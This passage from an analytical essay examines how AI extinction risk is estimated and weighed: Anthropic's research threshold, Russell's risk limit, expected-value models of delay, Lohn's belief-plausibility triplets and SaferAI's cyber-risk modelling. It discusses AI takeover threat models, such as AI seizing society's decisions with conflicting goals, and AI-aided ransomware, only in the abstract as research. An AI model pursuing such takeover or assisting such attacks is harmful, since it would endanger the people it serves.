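But an expectation needs its own evidence, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted those too. Outsiders could check a published forecast that the index would rise by at least 30 points in the next year. Without one, slow progress in 2027 wouldn't clearly show that the determination was wrong.

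The setting also makes the statement hard to interpret. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, and some investors will regard faster research as good news. The statement could still be true, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

#### What follows from meeting it

The policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 would have required it to stop training if certain thresholds were crossed, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The present policy has no automatic stop. At the research threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such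 as security strong enough to withstand attacks by top-tier states, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

A disputed measurement does less harm when it triggers logging and reports than when it triggers a halt. The new arrangement therefore makes a vague threshold easier to tolerate, but it also makes the threshold a weaker safeguard.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added a purely administrative threshold on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes that AI systems might go through six more generations once they start improving themselves.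 Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks at most, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so he isn't claiming that it takes 14 days to find out whether a model is safe.

### Tolerable levels of risk

Some safety researchers would set the limit on the risk itself rather than on a proxy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power. He puts the meltdown risk that society accepts from a nuclear plant at about one in a million per year, and suggests that a technology able to end humanity should have to meet a much lower limit, perhaps one in 100 million per year.

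The nuclear figure mixes a regulator's guideline with manufacturers' calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year. Manufacturers calculate lower risks for new designs, such as about one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. They combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, many of which are based on failures that engineers have counted over decades.

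Even so, meltdowns have been more frequent than the guideline allows. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the total includes old designs and a Soviet one that American regulators would not have licensed.

Nobody could show that an AI system met Russell's level of one in 100 million per year by running it and waiting. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below p, you need about 3/p years without an accident, which in this case is about 300 million years.

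A developer would have to rely on an argument instead, and the chance that the argument is wrong would swamp the result. Suppose that a safety argument had only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the bottom of Ord and colleagues' range for published papers, and that the yearly risk would be 1% if it was wrong:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is a risk of one in 100,000, or 1,000 times Russell's limit, even if there is no risk when the argument is correct. To get below the limit, the developer would need the chance that the argument is wrong to be less than one in a million.

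Russell's comparison has the advantage of not depending on a precise estimate of AI risk. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, a million times the limit. LeCun's upper bound of 0.01%, spread over a century, is one in a million a year, 100 times the limit. If both accepted the limit and treated their own credences as estimates of the risk, they would have to conclude that developers shouldn't proceed, even though their annual figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

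The disagreement is then about whether the limit is reasonable. In a population of about eight billion, a one in 100 million chance of extinction per year equals roughly 80 expected deaths a year, while road accidents kill more than a million people. Such a strict limit makes sense only if the permanent loss of humanity is far worse than the same number of separate deaths. Many people believe it is, but no measurement can show this.

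The limit also amounts to a ban until someone can show that they comply. Russell accepts this because he thinks developers who can't show their systems are safe have no right to release them. A critic could reply that no developer of a powerful general technology has ever met such a standard, and that Russell should argue for the ban directly. Either way, the figure expresses how much proof society should demand, and a regulator could enforce it only by refusing permission.

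## Expected-value calculations for speeding up or slowing down

An expected-value calculation weighs the danger of AI against its possible benefits to people, which Russell's limit doesn't do. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the best total. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood that would do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so it's worth spending $6 million on a wall that would prevent the damage. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $5 million and the wall would cost too much.

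The town can use its river records to decide between 5% and 10%, but there are no such records for human extinction, and so many lives are at stake that a tiny guessed probability can decide whether a policy seems worthwhile. With eight billion people alive, a policy that causes 10,000 deaths saves as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000. Someone who guesses a reduction of 1 in 100,000 will support the policy and someone who guesses 1 in 10 million will oppose it, and neither has evidence that the other is wrong.

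### Future generations and Pascal's wager

The stakes are much larger if they include people who might live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the galaxies around ours could support about 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses roughly 10¹⁴ potential lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a negligible part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 1% of a future lasting at least a billion years, which would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

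The 10²³ figure makes no difference to that conclusion. If the true number were a trillion times smaller, the losses from delay and from extinction would shrink by the same factor. The conclusion depends on three other assumptions: that the future could be very long, that people who may never exist matter as much as the living, and that delay lowers the risk.

The number of future lives matters when comparing extinction with present-day problems. Over a billion years, 10²³ people per century add up to 10³⁰ lives, so lowering the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth more than saving everyone alive today. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They object that this reasoning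 would always make extinction everyone's top priority.

The comparison fits a chance of 1 in 10²⁰, but not a risk of several per cent. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that. At 3%, the median AI expert's figure in the 2022 tournament, the expected toll is 240 million people now alive, so the risk is serious even without counting people who might one day live in distant galaxies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority for society. They dispute the evidence for such figures, which matters because even a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify halting AI development.

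People who think the risk is 10% can still make a Pascalian argument for a particular action, because the argument depends on how much the action changes the risk. Suppose a donor believes that a $1,000 gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. That saves an expected 0.008 of a life among people now alive, so the gift looks worthwhile only if the donor also counts the 10³⁰ future lives. But the donor can't rule out that the gift raises the risk by one in a trillion, in which case it would be enormously harmful in expectation.

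### Lives lost while waiting

The argument for speeding up has the same structure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but doesn't estimate how many deaths AI would prevent, or how soon. He also leaves out the chance that AI kills people, which has the same effect as setting it to zero.

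Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supplies numbers. This time he counts only people who are already alive, which is why he comes out much more favourable to speed than in 2003. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then lengthens the average life if:

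(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The 40 years come from population statistics. The 1,400 years come from real death rates among the young, but there is no evidence that AI would extend those rates to everyone. The answer also changes if you discount the future, for example by valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before.

| Life expectancy after AI | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
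|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

If there is a 50% risk that nobody can reduce, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. Both the zero and the nonzero discount rate are defensible, and facts about AI cannot be used to choose between them.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% rate. With an 80% risk that falls by a hundredth each year, the best delay is 14 years without discounting and 76 with it. He suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. That advice depends on his assumption that safety work would go especially fast at that stage, because researchers could learn most by studying the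 finished system.

Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the choice of whom to count had largely determined the answer. One pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another noted that people care about more than how long they live, including whether the world goes on after them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the paper's perspective as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a correct ethical view and is worth working out separately. The surgery comparison has another weakness, because a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people without the consent a patient gives before an operation.

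Even someone who cares only about the survival of humanity might not want to wait for perfect safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assumes that other dangers, such as nuclear war, continue until superintelligence arrives. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, or to nearly 5% if they carry a 0.5% risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, but calls any such estimate very speculative.

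### A break-even example

Both sides' arguments fit into one sum if you count only people now alive and treat all deaths equally. About 60 million people die each year. Call the share of those deaths that AI would eventually prevent f, and call the amount by which a one-year delay lowers the chance of extinction r. The delay costs 60 million × f lives and saves an expected 8 billion × r. These are equal when:

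r = 60 million × f / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points × f

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.375 percentage points to be worth it. Slow adoption of new treatments doesn't change this figure much, because the delay also postpones each stage of adoption by a year.

The table gives the net number of lives, in millions, that a one-year delay saves. A minus sign means the delay loses more lives than it saves.

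| Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | r = 0.1 points | r = 0.3 points | r = 0.5 points | r = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| 30% | −10 | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| 50% | −22 | −6 | 10 | 50 |
| 70% | −34 | −18 | −2 | 38 |

Someone who guesses that 50% of deaths are preventable and that a delay lowers extinction risk by 0.5 points should favour the delay, which saves 10 million lives. If she lowers the risk reduction to 0.3 points, the delay causes 6 million more deaths than it prevents. If she keeps the 0.5 points but raises the share of preventable deaths to 70%, it causes 2 million more than it prevents. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish 0.3 points from 0.5, or 50% from 70%.

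A person's p(doom) doesn't determine whether they should support a delay either. To lower the risk by 0.375 points, a one-year delay would have to remove about 4% of a 10% risk, an eighth of a 3% risk, or 99% of the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% who thinks an extra year would accomplish nothing should oppose the delay on this count. A delay could also raise the risk. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or computing power accumulating and making later progress more abrupt. The delay would then lose lives through the higher risk as well as through the wait itself.

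The break-even cut also depends on value judgements. If AI gave each patient it saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, counting years instead of deaths would lower the cut from 0.375 points to 0.09. Counting eight billion future people as well as those alive today would halve the original 0.375. Counting the 10³⁰ future lives in *Astronomical Waste* would reduce it to practically zero.

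| Input | Which side uses it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths, people alive, years they have left | Both | Population statistics |
| Share of deaths AI would prevent, or lifespan after AI | Mainly the case for speed | Guess |
| Effect of delay on extinction risk | Mainly the case for delay | Guess |
| Length and population of the future | Mainly the case for delay | Astronomy for the stars, speculation for the people |
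| Weight given to future people and later years | Both | Value judgement |

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have added wealth to the comparison. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In a simple version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They can stop at any time, keep their gains, and face no further risk.

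The best time to stop depends on how much a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as this value is below 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The amount Americans pay to avoid small risks of death implies a value of about 6 today. The value rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more attractive and another purchase matters less. How fast it rises depends on θ, a parameter that describes both how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how much people dislike risk.

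If θ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be about 1.6 times as rich and the cumulative risk would be 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, so they shouldn't use the AI at all. The 10% growth rate and 1% yearly risk are illustrative, and economists disagree about θ even for ordinary financial decisions.

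The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also cures diseases, because in the model extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk when θ is well above 1, and the case for speeding up again depends on how many deaths AI would prevent.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a fairly standard American figure, then removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. This argument works without counting the value of future generations, but it relies on an estimate of how much the money would reduce the risk, which is as much of a guess as r in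 the break-even example.

### The Economics of p(doom)

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start from a formula with four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over society's main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ that its goals start out right but later go wrong and can't be corrected. Each is conditional on the steps before it. Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate these four probabilities.

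They therefore chose values that reproduce well-known figures, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to the people named. For the superforecasters they use 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.38%. Matching that figure doesn't support the inputs, because 1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1 also give 0.38%. The second set makes AI certain to arrive but very unlikely to take over, so it has very different implications for policy.

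In the rest of the paper, Growiec and Prettner calculate what risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. With 30% growth after an AI takeover, 1.75% without one and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty if θ is 0.7, a 45% risk if θ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (One passage gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percentage sign to 0.0028.) They prefer values above 1, citing studies of individual behaviour, but acknowledge that applying them to human extinction is "uncharted territory".

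The very low figures also depend on a less visible input, the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, this would be one dollar a year. If θ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 in Jones's calculation. Resetting the level to match the 6, and leaving everything else alone, changes the answers:

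| θ | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, a planner would probably avoid such AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion no longer holds after the change, though the higher figures still assume that success would bring 30% growth forever.

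A simpler problem affects their claim that even at LeCun's low p(doom), a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. They set p₃ and p₄ to 0.01, which gives a risk of about 2% once AI has taken over. But LeCun's figure is below 0.01% because it also includes the chance that AI never arrives or never takes over. With a 0.01% risk, θ at 1 and the same growth and discount rates as before, the planner would give up about 0.2% of consumption. That would still be well over $100 billion a year worldwide, far more than anyone spends on AI safety. So their complaint about underinvestment could be right if the money could buy the safety, even though the 10% figure is wrong.

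### If these inputs, then this policy

Each of these models supports a conditional statement. For example, if AI's only benefit is growth, θ is 2 and Jones's other inputs hold, then people should accept a total risk of about 4%. A mathematician could check that without knowing anything about AI. Two officials who disagree about a delay may also find, by filling in the inputs, that they fear extinction to a similar degree but expect very different amounts of medical progress.

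Readers can easily miss that the conclusions of Bostrom's paper are conditional. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. One forum reader complained that the paper repeatedly moves from conditional statements to general ones. Another predicted that people would quote it as a case for acceleration, which Bostrom called plausible. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

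Most of the models also make an assumption about who decides. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls it "a big if" that society can make a collective decision about AI. Jones's planner can switch the AI off after four and a half years, but a company whose competitors keep theirs running may not feel able to. A government that pauses development at home may get only part of the reduction in risk it expected, or none. In the break-even example, if AI would prevent half of all deaths and a one-year worldwide pause would cut the risk by 0.5 points, the pause saves lives on balance. If a national pause led to just as many deaths through delay but cut the risk by only half as much, more lives would be lost than saved.

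## Ways to report uncertainty without a single probability

An expected-value calculation needs one probability for each outcome, even if the person who supplies it has almost no evidence. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for a policy than for a p(doom). In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) would keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, and that probability is much better suited to randomness than to ignorance.

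### Belief, plausibility and probability

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. He gives three measures of whether the next roll will show a star:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour. You know of one star, so it is 1/6.
- Probability, as Lohn calculates it, assumes that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen. One of those three has a star, so it is 1/3.
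- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against. Two faces are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the hidden faces. If you looked and found exactly one more star, all three numbers would be 2/6.

To apply this to AI, Lohn writes an opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, this confidence triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). Two people who both give a 25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 could then hold very different views:

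| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

More research would be pointless for someone with no ignorance, who knows what is on every face of the die and is only waiting for the roll. But it could completely change the mind of someone with 99.6% ignorance, who has hardly any evidence either way.

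Lohn also considers the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose estimates he gives as 25% and 0.1%. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce those figures. The groups could therefore agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the questions that would settle whether they did, but Lohn doubts it because the concerned group also cited evidence for catastrophe, such as more intelligent beings having driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

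The probability formula is the weakest part of the scheme, because it leaves out ignorance. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe, has no evidence against it and is otherwise ignorant has the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula turns this into a probability of 100%. Another common method splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives 62.5%. That method would also change the 25% in the second row of the table to 49.9%, so the two triplets have the same probability only under Lohn's formula.

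### Combining the opinions of experts

Lohn uses two witnesses to a murder to explain how to combine conflicting opinions. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Multiplying the reliabilities gives a weight of 60% to this impossible case, 20% to only Mrs Peacock being reliable, 15% to only Miss Scarlett, and 5% to neither.

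Dempster's rule discards the impossible 60% and scales up the rest, so belief in Mustard's guilt is 50% and in Plum's 37.5%. Yager's rule counts the 60% as ignorance, which leaves 20% for Mustard, 15% for Plum and 65% for "don't know".

Lohn's appendix applies these rules to two imaginary experts who say they are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean.

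| What the analyst assumes about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, with 30% reliability and shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

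Logarithmic pooling is a kind of averaging suited to experts who have read the same articles, whereas the other two rules treat each expert as a source of new evidence. The same expert statements produce belief values from 3% to 32% and plausibility values from 4.2% to 100%. Asking the experts what they meant would remove some of this variation, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

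The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because both opinions count as evidence against catastrophe under Dempster's rule, as they would in ordinary probability theory with a starting point of 50%. If the experts and the analyst had all started from 1% instead, answers of 15% and 20% would mean that both experts had independently found evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 81%.

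### Problems with the triplets

An expert who can't justify a p(doom) may not be able to justify a triplet either. In [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 while keeping N the same raises the probability from 25% to 40%. Nobody has evidence about AI precise enough to distinguish those two values of C. Lohn accepts that his measures, like probabilities, "attempt to quantify the unknowable", and that people have less practice with them. He replies that it may be easier to judge whether a witness is reliable than whether her claim is true, and that his main aim is clearer communication, not accuracy. That reply is a good defence of his two extra questions, which an expert can answer in words, but a weaker defence of the arithmetic.

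Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when sources conflict. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both doctors think it very unlikely.

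Defenders of the rule blame the inputs, because each doctor gave zero to the other's diagnosis and ordinary probability theory would give the same result from those zeros. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, the weight on a tumour falls from 100% to about 1%, while meningitis and concussion get 47% each. Yager's rule avoids the problem without this reliability adjustment by assigning nearly all the weight to ignorance.

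With only two outcomes, Dempster's rule has a less dramatic fault that matters more for AI. If one expert's triplet is [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another's is [0.01, 0.99, 0], the rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. That is the triplet for a fair coin, with no ignorance, even though the experts contradict each other and the method is meant to keep ignorance separate from randomness.

Decision-makers also need a rule for turning belief and plausibility into a decision. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a government would reject the measure if it went by belief (0.1%) and adopt it if it went by plausibility (99.7%). Plausibility is high for almost anything people know little about, so acting on it would mean spending most on the least understood dangers. Lohn seems untroubled by this, and notes that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" might motivate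 stronger policies.

Different decisions can sensibly call for different standards. High plausibility may be enough to justify paying for research, while a ban that puts companies out of business may need substantial belief. But someone still has to choose the standard for each decision, and neither number helps with that.

### Ranges of probabilities

A range such as "between 2% and 20%" is simpler. For the die, the lowest and highest possible chances of a star are 1/6 and 4/6, the same as belief and plausibility. But Lohn warns that the two approaches can give different results when experts conflict. For his two experts, the range would be 15% to 20%, which doesn't contain the 4.2% from Dempster's rule.

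A range is most useful when it falls entirely on one side of the point where the decision changes. The town that could prevent $100 million of flood damage with a $6 million wall should build it if the chance of a flood is above 6%. A range of 8% to 15% justifies the wall, and a range of 1% to 4% rules it out. If the range is 3% to 12%, the council needs either a best guess within the range or a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

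A range of 0% to 100% also can't express total ignorance in a way that lets a person learn from new evidence. Suppose a finding is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. It would move a range of 1% to 50% to about 2% to 67%, but it would leave 0% to 100% unchanged, because evidence of this kind can't move a probability of zero or one. Triplets handle this case better, since combining [0, 0, 1], which represents total ignorance, with an expert's [0.2, 0, 0.8] gives [0.2, 0, 0.8].

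The ends of a range are usually guesses too, so a forecaster who says "2.3% to 18.7%" has given two falsely precise numbers.

### Confidence in a probability

A forecaster can also give a probability and describe separately how good the basis for it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide this confidence into three parts:

- reliability of the evidence: how far the estimate depends on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions;
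- range of reasonable opinion: how much informed people could disagree;
- responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate might change with further study.

In 2007, US intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in the Syrian desert was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so the CIA director reported the conclusion to President Bush with low confidence. Bush decided not to bomb the site. Four years later, President Obama's advisers gave estimates as far apart as 60% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The evidence was weaker than in the Syrian case and the disagreement wider, but Obama ordered a raid, partly because the agencies had run out of ways to learn more and there was less to gain from waiting.

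Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. All of these factors affected the answers. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether people wanted to wait. When analysts said more study was unlikely to change their estimate, support for waiting averaged 5.0 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. In another experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated the three parts of their confidence in each. The three ratings were the same only 17% of the time, and the differences between them followed a pattern from question to question.

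The experiments show that people can understand and use this information, but not that it leads them to better decisions. Under strict expected-value reasoning, a 10% chance should count the same whether it comes from a large study or a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that the strength of the evidence still matters ethically, since many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete justification.

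Responsiveness matters even on the strict view. Suppose the town puts the chance of a flood at 5%, so it doesn't build the wall and expects to lose $5 million. A survey of the river would show, with equal probability, that the true chance is 1% or 9%. The town would then build the wall only in the 9% case. Its expected cost would be $3.5 million, the average of a $1 million expected flood loss and $6 million for the wall, so the survey is worth up to $1.5 million. If the survey couldn't change the estimate, it would be worth nothing, even though the town would still start with an estimate of 5%.

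Low confidence in an estimate of AI risk isn't automatically a reason to wait. A forecaster who says "10%, but a year of research could move me to 2% or 30%" gives a government a reason to fund the research, and perhaps to delay choices it can't reverse. A 10% estimate doesn't provide either reason if the forecaster can't think of anything that would change it before 2030.

### Modelling the risk in more detail

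Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take the opposite approach to Lohn's. They considered methods that represent ignorance directly, including the theory behind belief and plausibility, but thought that the computation could be too demanding. Instead they break a risk into many small probabilities and quantities. Their method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, has six steps:

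1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful one.
3. Estimate these inputs for a world without AI, using past rates where they exist.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each input.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. Language models playing the part of experts can answer too.
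6. Run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them.

With invented numbers, ten criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would do $5 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four inputs by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to about $25 million. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so it doesn't mix optimists' and pessimists' values as Bates's simulation does.

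*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different security specialists.

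The ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and the language model. The experts' estimates of the rise in damage were much higher, in places more than ten times as large. The two sets of probabilities were close, with an average difference of under 6%, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three such quantities go into the product, so halving each would cut the total to an eighth. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

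In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, part of the apparent reduction came from the shape of the language model's ranges. If the most likely number of attackers is 10, the lowest possible number is 1 and the highest is 40, the simulation's formula gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10, so the risk appears to fall by about a quarter although the best guess hasn't changed.

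| Input for the ransomware scenario | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | Counts of known groups, narrowed by assumptions | Judgement |
| Attempts per group per year | Sparse reports and judgement | Judgement |
| Chance of success at each stage | Incident reports and judgement, since data are rare | Judgement, guided by test scores |
| Damage per attack | Published ransoms and costs, with adjustments | Judgement |
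| What the AI can do | Not needed | Measured test scores |

Even the inputs with data involve a good deal of guesswork. Murray and colleagues start from the 193 groups affiliated with LockBit, once the largest ransomware service. They assume 150 groups for each of the top three services and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700, and then assume that about 200 of these have the right size and skill. They narrow this further to a most likely figure of 10, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. Ransoms are easier to measure but unstable. The average payment to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025.

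The test scores are real measurements, but no data connect them to crime, so someone has to guess how many more businesses will pay a ransom once an AI can solve a certain hacking puzzle. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about the project, a reader suspected that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than the model. The reply conceded that relying on two hacking benchmarks was probably the main limitation. The models also leave out improvements in defence, entirely new kinds of attack, and the likelihood that a higher success rate will attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

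The approach still has two advantages over a p(doom). An outsider who thinks that 10 groups is too few can change that input and see how the result changes. Some of the predictions can also be proved wrong. One of the models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, and Murray and colleagues note that security companies should be able to see such a rise. If AI reaches that point and the rise doesn't come, something in the model is wrong.

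These advantages depend on having a baseline. Thousands of ransomware attacks happen with or without AI, so an analyst can ask how AI changes the rate. There is no such rate for humans losing control of a superintelligence, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline step works differently for loss of control. A model of that risk with forty inputs would contain forty judgements, and its detail could make the result look better supported than a single guess.

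Forecasters can be specific with simpler methods, by stating the event, date, threshold and condition behind an estimate. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey of security experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. Respondents estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level exploits.

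### Two claims rewritten

Yampolskiy's 99.999999% chance that AI ends humanity has no deadline, and its last six digits have no evidence behind them. Someone who accepts his argument that nobody can control superintelligence forever could instead write:

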